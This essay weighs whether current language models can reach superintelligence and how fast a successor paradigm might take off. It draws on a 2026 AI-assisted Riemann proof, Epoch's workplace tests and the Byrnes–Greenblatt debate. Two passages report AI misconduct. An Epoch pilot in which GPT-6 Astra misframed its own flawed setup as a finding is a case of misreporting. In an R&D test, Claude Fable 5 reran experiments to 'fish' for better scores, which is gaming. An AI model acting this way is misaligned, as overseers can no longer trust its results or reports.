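The sum converges when the real part of s is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, which would put tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In the attempt, it had shown that at least 67.2% of the zeros are where Riemann thought, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Three months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with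 Claude.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and it ran to 17 million lines. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Then they ran the proof through several independently written checkers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports another full check, which covered all 175,187 files and found no errors.

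It is harder to say how much of the proof was Claude's work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a timeline that begins with a result OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends on November 16. Alpöge had seen how to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and he steered the search towards a similar situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He was especially struck by Claude's suggestion for how long to make a chain of constructions called theta lifts. He says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof. It seems that Alpöge chose the direction and Claude did much of the technical work, including some inventive steps.

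In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Gary Marcus (2026) says he thinks current AI couldn't have produced the proof alone, and that if AGI had arrived, Claude wouldn't have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it. He may be right about the Claude of November 2026. We know from the history of the proof how much help Claude had, but nobody ran the same search without Alpöge, so we can only guess how much of that help it needed.

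Alpöge had worked in a similar way with the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster on the equations of fluid flow. Scientific American reports that they made slow progress with Anthropic's models until August 15, when they proved that the equations for a frictionless fluid can break down. Lean confirmed the proof. But Buckmaster found the models' English explanation barely readable, and the pair had to work through it step by step. In both cases, experts chose an approach and the models took it further than the experts had.

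Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the Riemann proof introduced no new techniques. Alpöge disagrees and describes new ideas in Fourier analysis. Other mathematicians will need time to settle this. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof, still a draft in late November, relies on thirteen intermediate claims that it doesn't prove in ordinary mathematical language. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has used Claude to cut the Lean version to 76,000 lines, so the proof's length may be less of an obstacle than it first seemed.

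Almost nobody expected an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis this soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date was 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at a dinner the night before the announcement asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. That people who know a lot about mathematics or forecasting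 misjudged the limits of language models is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what these models will never do.

### What the proof means for the claim that language models will never get there

Steven Byrnes made a claim of this kind in 2025, using the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that resists effort. Mathematicians had worked on it for more than 150 years before a mathematician with a language model finished it in weeks. The proof doesn't directly refute Byrnes, because calling a problem resistant isn't the same as predicting that language models will never solve it, but it does take away a convenient example.

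Byrnes had already softened part of his position by then. In a February 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he said he no longer predicts that language models will "plateau". He pointed out that chess engines haven't plateaued, because they keep getting better at chess. He now says that language models have shortcomings that will never go away, while their other abilities may keep improving. He also admitted that language models have achieved more than he would have predicted if pressed.

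If mathematics is like chess, the Riemann proof fits this view. Marcus makes almost the same comparison, to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which didn't lead to much outside chess. But Byrnes also told Shapira that language models do worse the further they get from anything people have already done, and the proof is some evidence against that claim. Williams quotes Tao as saying in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure" that proving it requires new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If they are right, Claude helped to produce new mathematics or a connection of that kind.

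How much the proof should change a forecaster's estimate depends on how likely it would have been if language models could never reach superintelligence. Suppose a forecaster was 30% confident before the proof that current methods can produce superintelligence, and thinks a proof in 2026 was twice as likely if that is true as if it is false. Their odds should rise from 3:7 to 6:7, which is 46% confidence. If they think the proof was five times as likely, their confidence should rise to 68%. Someone who regards mathematics as a special case might barely change their estimate.

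Mathematics does have special advantages. A computer can check a proof, so developers can automatically reward a model for correct proofs, and an agent can discard its own mistakes. Marcus adds that Claude and Alpöge relied on Mathlib, which hundreds of people or more built over several years and which has no equivalent in medicine or business.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, agrees that checking matters but draws a much more worrying conclusion. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that the methods should generalise to making AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Much of his disagreement with Marcus is therefore about how many important tasks have a clear test. Parts of AI research do, since a researcher can measure whether a new algorithm trains a network faster, and a model could try thousands of variations.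 Other tasks are harder to test, and Williams points out that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof is therefore better evidence that current methods can automate AI research than that they can match people at everything.

### Ordinary work and easy questions

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tests models on its own work. The tasks include designing graphics and planning research projects, and Epoch holds the models to the same standard as its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

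This doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work, and the models may have earned their points on the easier parts. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

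In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models in November met the employee standard. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. These weaknesses matter a great deal for automating AI research, which requires deciding which experiments are worth running and noticing when one has gone wrong.

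These are weaknesses of current models, though, and the question is what current methods can produce. Epoch's results show how quickly models can improve. When the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job in February, AI failed every task, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade. By October, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. In November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, compared with 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the October and November scores are comparable, one new version of Claude closed about half of the remaining gap to 100%. It would be rash to extrapolate from this, because the last points may be much harder to gain than the earlier ones, and Epoch is a single small employer with unusual work.

 

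*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy and that make a leading model look silly when it fails them. One asks how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

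Some of that drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors falling at random, will get four answers in a row right with probability

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89

and a hundred in a row with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A small error rate can thus ruin a long project, unless the model notices its errors and fixes them. In mathematics Lean catches them. In Epoch's pilot experiment nothing did.

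Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did with text. This is a gap in generality, but it doesn't look fundamental, given how high the scores already are. Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because a failure would be surprising, so the results don't indicate how often models fail at everyday tasks.

Learning from little experience may be a more serious problem. A writer for *Transformer* learned to drive in about 50 hours. Waymo's driving system, which isn't a language model, has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Language models trained on what people have written about driving still can't drive. Needing so much experience may not matter much for a common task, because a company can gather the experience once and copy the result into every car. It matters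 more in a new science, where there isn't much experience to learn from.

### The sealed box

In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a reader asked why an AI that imitates people well couldn't also invent things as people do. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world inside, and nobody opens it for the equivalent of thousands of years. The test is whether the models would build new sciences and technologies in that time, as humanity has since 30,000 BC without anyone handing it textbooks. He thinks this is "fundamentally impossible with LLMs as we know them today".

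Byrnes thinks language models cope badly with a large body of interconnected ideas when nothing like it was in their training, even if they write their discoveries into textbooks and read them before each task. He compares them to a series of competent adults who have never seen linear algebra. Each works for one hour, then leaves notes for a replacement. He doubts that they would ever invent the subject, however good the notes, because a person needs more than an hour to absorb the concepts well enough to add to them.

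The alternative is to keep updating the models' weights, which requires some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If the models rely on their own judgment, Byrnes expects their errors to build up over the centuries until the whole project fails. He concludes that the process needs some kind of ground truth, which he thinks amounts to an objective that the system pursues. Over time, what the system learned by pursuing that objective would outweigh what it had learned from people.

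The reader objected that this only shows today's models are poor imitators. People can learn new subjects, so a good enough imitation of people should too. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate someone who knows category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, and someone who doesn't, but not the process of learning it. He argued that a model trained on the diaries of a thousand students learning category theory would learn the theory and the usual misconceptions about it, but not how to make sense of a subject that nobody has invented yet.

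That reply is plausible, but it is a prediction about how far training generalises, and such predictions about language models have often been wrong. The reader thought that a language model with more RL and some change to its memory could probably succeed in the box. Another commenter suggested that models could learn continually by checking their own work and updating on whatever surprises them, as people do. Byrnes complains that many people who work on language models assume somebody will solve continual learning but don't think about how. His complaint is fair, since neither commenter described a working method.

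The Riemann proof helps with part of this. Lean runs without a human, so it could go in the box and stop false theorems from piling up. The models could add each new theorem to a growing library. A sealed box of mathematicians therefore seems much more feasible than Byrnes's argument suggests. But Lean doesn't measure whether a theorem is deep or pointless, and Alpöge chose the direction for the Riemann proof. In other sciences, the models would have to run experiments in their virtual world and interpret them more carefully than GPT-6 Astra did for Epoch.

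Whether a superintelligence has to pass the box test is also debatable. A system might meet Genewein and colleagues' definition by using existing human knowledge to outperform tens of thousands of experts, yet still stagnate if left alone for several centuries. Byrnes's definition puts more weight on figuring things out, so the test is close to central for him. A forecaster who cites the test should say which definition they are using.

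Nobody can run the full experiment, but researchers could run a smaller one. They could train a model on data that leave out a whole branch of mathematics, then see whether many copies of it, working together for months, could develop that branch. If the copies succeeded, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view. Failure would support his view less strongly, because a better model might succeed.

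### What people have estimated

Published opinions on whether current methods are enough are hard to compare because they address different questions. Before he left Meta in 2025, Yann LeCun said that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", according to Transformer. Because he said "just", his claim doesn't rule out a language model with substantial additions, although his later work suggests that he wants something more radical. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described 2020 to 2025 as the "age of scaling" and said that the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His remark is about what researchers should do next, and he didn't give a probability.

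Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in a 2026 podcast interview that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation". He put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%. His estimate is about AGI, so his figure for superintelligence could be quite different. It's also unclear whether the missing ideas would replace existing techniques or improve them.

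The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 researchers for a 2025 report on the future of the field, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Most respondents were academics, and they answered well before the mathematical results of 2026. Someone who expects a language model with continual learning to reach AGI could have answered either way, depending on whether they counted continual learning as a current approach.

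Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave separate estimates for AGI and superintelligence in a 2025 comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. Assuming that AGI, by which he meant the full automation of AI research, arrives before 2035, he put the chance that language models basically scale to it at about 65%. He guessed 30% for superintelligence "made basically by scaling LLMs", and said he felt even more confused about that. He added that he hadn't thought the view through and might change it substantially. Someone who saw only the 65% figure would greatly overestimate the chance he gives to language models scaling to superintelligence.

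Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer that "it isn't clear", and give no number, in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that people used to say language models could think only in a single pass, until developers trained them to produce and review long chains of reasoning. They also think other approaches might succeed if language models don't, so their warning about superintelligence doesn't depend on the answer.

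Companies' actions are also some evidence. Transformer reports that OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer, to study new architectures. A company certain of its current design would have less reason to do this. But a company of OpenAI's size can easily afford such a hedge, and a new architecture could still belong to the current paradigm.

### Mistakes in reading the evidence

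The most common mistake is to treat a benchmark score as a measure of general ability. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, yet they were 17 points apart when tested on Epoch's real work. Hong and colleagues explain that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. The Riemann proof is in effect a very hard benchmark with one question, so it shouldn't be treated as a measure of general ability either.

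Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they raise the standard after each success. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, propose a new definition under which a proof must give people insight and understanding, which AI proofs so far haven't done. That may well be what mathematicians ought to value. But someone who predicted that AI couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis can't adopt the new definition afterwards and claim to have been right. The team behind SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions, handled this better. They had advertised it as a test on which people "still" surpass the leading models, and they have since crossed those words out.

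Raising the bar after an AI system clears it is sometimes right. Researchers learned from a chess program's success that chess needs less general intelligence than they had thought, and the same may turn out to be true of mathematics. Readers can tell an honest revision from an excuse by checking whether the new bar follows from a reason the person gave beforehand. Marcus, for example, has said since 2024 that methods that depend on checking would help mathematics more than other fields, so he is entitled to say it now.

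It is just as easy to mistake the latest failure for a permanent limit. Claude's failed attempt in August suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was out of reach, but by November it clearly wasn't. A failure is stronger evidence of a limit when it persists through several generations of models, or when there is an argument for why more training can't fix it. Byrnes at least offers such an argument, which makes the sealed box more interesting than a list of language models' mistakes this year.

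Forecasters can protect themselves against most of these mistakes by writing down in advance what would change their minds. For example, one person who replied to Greenblatt said he would take it as strong evidence that progress needs a new paradigm if language models haven't come close to fully automating AI research by 2030 to 2032. He expects growth in computing power to slow and easily available data to run short in those years.

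## Estimate when a successor could arrive and how suddenly

If superintelligence needs a new paradigm, when it will arrive and how much warning people will have are separate questions. People who think it does need one often conclude both that it must be decades away and that everyone will see it coming. But a new method could take thirty years to find and then reach superintelligence within months, or it could be found in 2028 and improve slowly for a decade.

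### The Lindy calculation

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander uses the ages of earlier discoveries to estimate when the next big one will arrive. He applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects something equally important in about nine more years. Modern deep learning is sixteen years old, so the same rule gives sixteen more years for a discovery of that importance.

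The rule follows from assuming that today is a random moment in a method's reign. Suppose a method has led the field for a years. If today is a random moment, the fraction of the reign that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The method will last more than t further years only if that fraction is below a/(a + t), so

P(more than t further years) = a / (a + t)

This equals one half when t = a, which gives Alexander's nine and sixteen years. The chance that the successor has arrived reaches 25% when the formula equals three quarters, at t = a/3, which is three years for an advance like the transformer and a little over five for one like deep learning. Alexander warns that halving the median would give the wrong answer, because the distribution has a heavy tail. Under the formula, there is a 10% chance that the transformer's successor takes more than 81 years,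 and the average wait is infinite.

By Alexander's argument, then, even someone sure that AGI needs another discovery of this size should give it a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years. He points out that people who expect language models to reach AGI think that will take about as long anyway.

### How much the answer moves

In another common version of Lindy's Law, the expected remaining life equals the age. Squaring the formula gives a distribution with that property and a thinner tail. The tail is thinner still if the chance of a successor is the same every year, here set so that the median stays at a.

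| Advance and assumption | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the transformer, Alexander's rule | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Like the transformer, formula squared | 1.4 years | 3.7 years | 19 years |
| Like the transformer, same chance every year | 3.7 years | 9 years | 30 years |
| Like deep learning, Alexander's rule | 5.3 years | 16 years | 144 years |
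| Like deep learning, formula squared | 2.5 years | 6.6 years | 35 years |
| Like deep learning, same chance every year | 6.6 years | 16 years | 53 years |

The choice of tail moves the early dates by a few years and the late ones by decades. The choice of advance matters even more. Alexander's timeline includes chain of thought, which dates from 2024. The 25% date is eight months away if AGI needs only one more idea of that size, but almost twenty years away if it needs something as big as the multilayer networks that researchers introduced in 1967. To use the rule, a forecaster must already have a view on how big the missing discovery is, which is a large part of what people disagree about.

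Nine years without a successor to the transformer is also very little data. A gap that long would have a 5% chance if such discoveries came every three years on average, a 41% chance if they came every ten years, and a 91% chance if they came once a century. The gap is therefore some evidence against very frequent breakthroughs, but almost no evidence about whether they come once a decade or once a century. The dates are also uncertain, because people may need years to recognise how important a discovery is. Steven Byrnes describes deep learning as a backwater as late as 2012, and the next discovery might already have been published in an obscure paper.

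A discovery as big as the transformer may also not be the one AGI needs. It might greatly improve video generation and nothing else. If there is an even chance that it is the right one, Alexander's 25% falls to about 13%.

Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than Lindy's Law suggests. The easy discoveries may be gone, but fields usually add researchers fast enough to keep the time between advances roughly constant, and AI has added them at an unprecedented pace. But the wait for a successor depends on how many of them are looking for one. Llion Jones, who helped invent the transformer, complains that the success of the current paradigm has stifled the research freedom that produced it (Sakana AI, 2026). Jones has a research group to promote, since he is chief technology officer of Sakana AI, a Japanese company that has set up a group to look for a successor. Still, most of the new researchers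 are plausibly improving language models.

The Lindy calculation gives good reason to doubt anyone who is certain that a successor is imminent or decades away, but it is too rough to justify choosing 25% over 10% or 40%.

### Dates from other arguments

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) says the next paradigm is "probably 5 to 25 years" off, though he adds that nobody knows. Alexander's rule assigns that range a probability of just under 40%, whichever of his two advances one starts from, and spreads the rest over earlier and later dates. Byrnes doubts the earlier dates because researchers seem so far from understanding the brain's algorithm. To those who find five years absurdly soon, he replies that language models went from nonexistent in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that much of that time went into building data centres and training experts, which won't delay the next paradigm.

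One commenter on the post starts from the price of computation instead. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. In 2025 that much computing cost about $200,000, and the commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. If AGI becomes possible around the time researchers can afford many experiments on that scale, it should become possible about now. The commenter didn't think this justified a probability much above 25% for AGI in the next ten years, and settled on around 20% if progress with language models stalls. Another reader asked why the estimate should be based on one lifetime of computation when evolution needed vastly more to produce the brain. Nobody in the thread had a decisive answer, and the 20% is best read as a guess with some reasoning behind it.

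### From discovery to full scale

The transformer appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022. Alexander thinks most of those five years went into scaling up, which has now been done, so a new method may need less time to mature. If somebody finds a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it can quickly give it enough computing power to train networks the size of a human brain.

He also argues that the change of paradigm may barely affect the overall trend. While language models keep improving with scale, companies have little reason to risk trying anything else. If they stop improving, there will be "a few months of confusion" while companies try the proposals they already have, and then progress will resume from where it stopped. Extrapolating from language models could therefore give the right date for AGI even if AGI isn't a language model.

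The first half of this argument is convincing, because the chips exist and their owners would want to use them. The second half assumes that a good enough proposal will be available when it is needed, which the Lindy calculation left uncertain. It also assumes that a new method can use the existing clusters, although Richard Sutton's 20-watt learner, for example, is meant for a very different kind of hardware. And there is no particular reason to expect a different learning algorithm to improve at the old rate; Byrnes thinks it would improve far faster.

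### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

Byrnes bases his two low estimates, a thousandth of GPT-4's training computation and 0 to 30 person-years of research, on his view of how the brain works. The human cortex consists of about 100 million units with much the same layered structure. Its design has to fit in a small genome and changed little between chimpanzees and humans, yet it enabled humans to invent farming and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet.

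An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a thing if it existed, given how much money they could make from it. Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely arrive years later than they could have, but he gives counterexamples, including wheels on suitcases.

The 0 to 30 person-years start only with the new paradigm's first impressive results. Byrnes thinks getting a brain-like system to do anything impressive will be very hard, partly because language models have raised the standard for what counts as impressive. Such a system learns without imitation, so it has to work everything out from scratch, as AlphaZero did with chess. He can't think of an obstacle that would stop it just above human level but not much earlier. After that, developers could add neurons, raise the speed and make copies. If they got stuck, they could consult some 100,000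 neuroscience papers whose relevance would suddenly be clear.

Most stories of a fast takeoff need AI to speed up AI research. Byrnes explains why his doesn't by using a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. In *AI 2027*, recalcitrance is high and rising, but takeoff is fast because the effort, most of it by AIs, rises even faster. Byrnes forecasts a fast takeoff with ordinary effort because he expects recalcitrance to be low. In his forecast, AI doing its own research would only shorten a takeoff that was already short.

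Byrnes's numbers are roughly consistent with each other. A thousandth of GPT-4's training is 2 × 10²² operations. He expects researchers in practice to use something like ten H100s, data-centre chips that can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, ten of them would finish in 23 days, fairly close to the "couple weeks" he gives for training a system to adult level. It is uncertain whether the brain's algorithm really needs so little computation. One commenter objected that the brain's advantage lies in moving information between its connections, which chips do badly, and quoted an estimate from OpenAI's o3 model that matching it would take 5,000 modern GPUs. The commenter hadn't checked o3's working, so the figure is weak evidence, but the objection is reasonable. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) likewise expects that whatever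 lets humans learn quickly will need more computation of some kind.

### Greenblatt's objections

Commenter Ryan Greenblatt expects weak early versions of the new paradigm to run on big clusters alongside language models. Such a version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. He thinks the new paradigm would blend into the existing trend, perhaps making it steeper, because almost any method can make some use of human examples. On the idea of a simple core, he says a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, but developing one still took many years of research.

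He also disputes what AlphaZero's history shows. Its close relative AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the 1,000th best human player to somewhat better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. That is a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations, measured against the spread of ability among human Go players, for a bit less than three times the computation. A single run can make progress look misleadingly fast, so Greenblatt settles on 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. If s is that number, then improving by d standard deviations multiplies the compute by

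10^(d/s)

He puts a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman one 7.5 above it, so the difference, d, is 5.5. The multiple is about 24 if s = 4 and about 560 if s = 2, and his own range of 30 to 300 falls between these.

Greenblatt expects language models to improve more slowly. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), he estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations, with "huge error bars". GPT-4, for example, scored about 1 standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, the same gap of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times the effective compute.

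How long this takes depends on how much compute the first human-level system uses. If it already fills the largest data centre in the world, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, a further factor of 30 to 300 takes one and a half to two and a half years. If it runs on ten H100s, a factor of 300 means 3,000 chips, about three times what the Olmo team used, and a large company could start the run that day. Greenblatt's AlphaGo figures therefore support a slow takeoff only if Byrnes is badly wrong about hardware, as Greenblatt thinks he is.

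### Byrnes's answers

Another commenter supported Greenblatt by arguing that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of separate innovations. If there are twenty, researchers might have proto-AGI after finding a few and then need a lot of work to find the rest. Byrnes answered that he had never denied there would be weak versions. He said a system with half the pieces would be worse than a language model, so nobody would find it impressive, and the 0 to 30 person-years in his estimate wouldn't have started yet. A third reader added that someone who copies a steam engine part by part may find that it does nothing until the last part is in place.

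This answer preserves Byrnes's estimate, but partly by measuring the takeoff from a later starting point. If the half-finished version draws no attention, the takeoff looks sudden to outsiders, however many years of work came before it. That is still bad news for anyone hoping for a warning, but the people building the system would have seen it improve the whole time.

Byrnes doubts that mixing in human examples would help. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and asks what he means. A module that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would get in the way of her learning. Greenblatt replies that language models don't simply repeat things either, since training on random code makes them better in many other contexts. He thinks the real question is whether developers can make any use of human data at all. It would be surprising if they couldn't, since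 AlphaGo's developers did.

Byrnes then compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which were respectable players until a new method overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison supports his view rather than Byrnes's scenario of a brain in a basement. It suggests that language models will first automate a good deal of human work, and that a new paradigm will then pass the best humans over a year or two with vast computing power.

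### What the record of language models adds

Byrnes returned to this argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). If machine learning methods normally improve through thousands of small discoveries over many years, a successor should too, and takeoff would be slow. Takeoff could be fast if researchers get close to a new method's limits soon after finding it. By common estimates, better algorithms make language models three or four times more efficient every year, which suggests gradual improvement over many years. Byrnes thinks these estimates mix up different kinds of improvement. He estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm itself, beyond the transformer and sensible settings for it, add up to less than a factor of ten since 2018.

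He tests this on nanochat, a small open model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, a factor of about 600. Byrnes suggests it might break down like this:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (tuning to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

The individual factors are rough guesses, chosen to fit the total. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues ran small-scale experiments on the main innovations of the period and could account for less than a factor of ten. According to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the research group's summary of the paper, most of the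 gain came from innovations that help more as training runs get bigger, including the change to the transformer.

So a few large ideas produced most of the progress, as Byrnes would expect, but they did so on large clusters, as Greenblatt would expect. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that the most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that needed less than a tenth of the chip-hours of a comparable Meta model, also work best at scale. A successor with this property would look mediocre in a small experiment and show its strength only when somebody risked a large run on it. Byrnes replies that his paradigm would be different, because it wouldn't depend on training data and would need little enough compute to test quickly. He also says, rightly, that an analogy with language models isn't strong evidence either way.

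Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to Byrnes's basement scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group gets there. He calls the figure unstable and says he would go slightly higher out of deference to people who disagree. He gives about a 20% chance to a milder surprise, a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress at some point before extreme superintelligence. He thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate that possibility, which is relevant even to those who reject Byrnes's scenario.

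### If AI finds the successor

All of these dates are for a search done by people. If language models could do it, decades of research might take only a few years. Greenblatt's median guess is that a company going as fast as it can would make about five years' worth of progress in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. If the search for new paradigms sped up by the same factor, Alexander's three years would shrink to about seven months and his nine years to less than two.

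Most public evidence suggests that AI wasn't close to inventing a new paradigm in 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two leading models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after a correction for its slower training, and seems to have done it by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved none of the improvement, but reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, which it said was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably memorised the paper still fell short of its result, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as having them. The task also required only a modest improvement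 to current methods, and inventing a new paradigm would be much harder.

AI does better when it can improve something step by step against a score. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a survey from a Chinese technology site, describes AIDE², a system that ran unattended for eight days and found seven successive improvements to itself, which also helped on tasks it hadn't seen. There was no evidence that the improved version was better at making the next improvement. AIDE² changed only the software around the model. On the AI4AI-Bench benchmark, most agents don't change the core learning algorithm, the part a new paradigm would replace.

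Judging the results is expensive as well. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a later survey from the same site, cites a study in which checking made up 75% to 94% of the cost of self-improvement. The survey also reports that AI writes more than three quarters of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of code changes go through with very little human involvement. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents a system that does everything from the idea to the finished paper. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a conference workshop, but the workshop accepts 70% of submissions. At the end of November, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in its *Technical primer* that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

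However, Owen and Bye call progress "exceptionally fast" and say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier, so it would be unwise to assume that any of these failures will last.

AI may still be poorly suited to searching for a new paradigm. Automated research works well when a measurable score improves as the search gets closer to its goal. If a successor's advantage appears only in large runs, every serious test is expensive. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system does nothing impressive until it is nearly complete, tests are cheap but show hardly any measurable progress before that point.

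Byrnes himself expects language models to be a helpful tool in the search, like Google or a programming library. He isn't sure he would care if they found the successor by themselves, because he worries about the world after that point. But whether they do so matters a lot for a forecast of warning time. One commenter on his post noted that language models would presumably have to match human researchers before they could invent something better. The world would then have had a very obvious warning, and a large AI company would probably be the first to own the new method.

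### Warning, actors and data centres

Byrnes expects almost no warning. He thinks the new AI would go from obscure to superintelligent in two years at most, probably before anyone had sold it or even used it much inside the company that built it. Shortly before that, he expects it to be a niche technique with a few enthusiasts, as probabilistic programming is today. Safety methods would therefore have to be ready while the technique still looked irrelevant. A group with a big lead that kept its algorithm secret could pause to run tests, but Byrnes thinks this would gain months at best.

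Greenblatt expects takeoff to last from about six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. During that time, outsiders could notice the large clusters automating AI research. In Alexander's view, the main warning is the progress of language models, which people can already watch, and the leading companies would probably be the same as now.

These views lead to opposite opinions on regulating AI through large data centres. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The training run that Byrnes imagines is 500 times smaller than that threshold. Because tens of thousands of groups could carry it out, he thinks knowing the location of every giant data centre would make a government only marginally safer. The research he fears consists of people playing with toy models and publishing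 the results, and he sees no realistic way to regulate that. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the researchers who want to replace them, since those researchers can say they don't like language models either.

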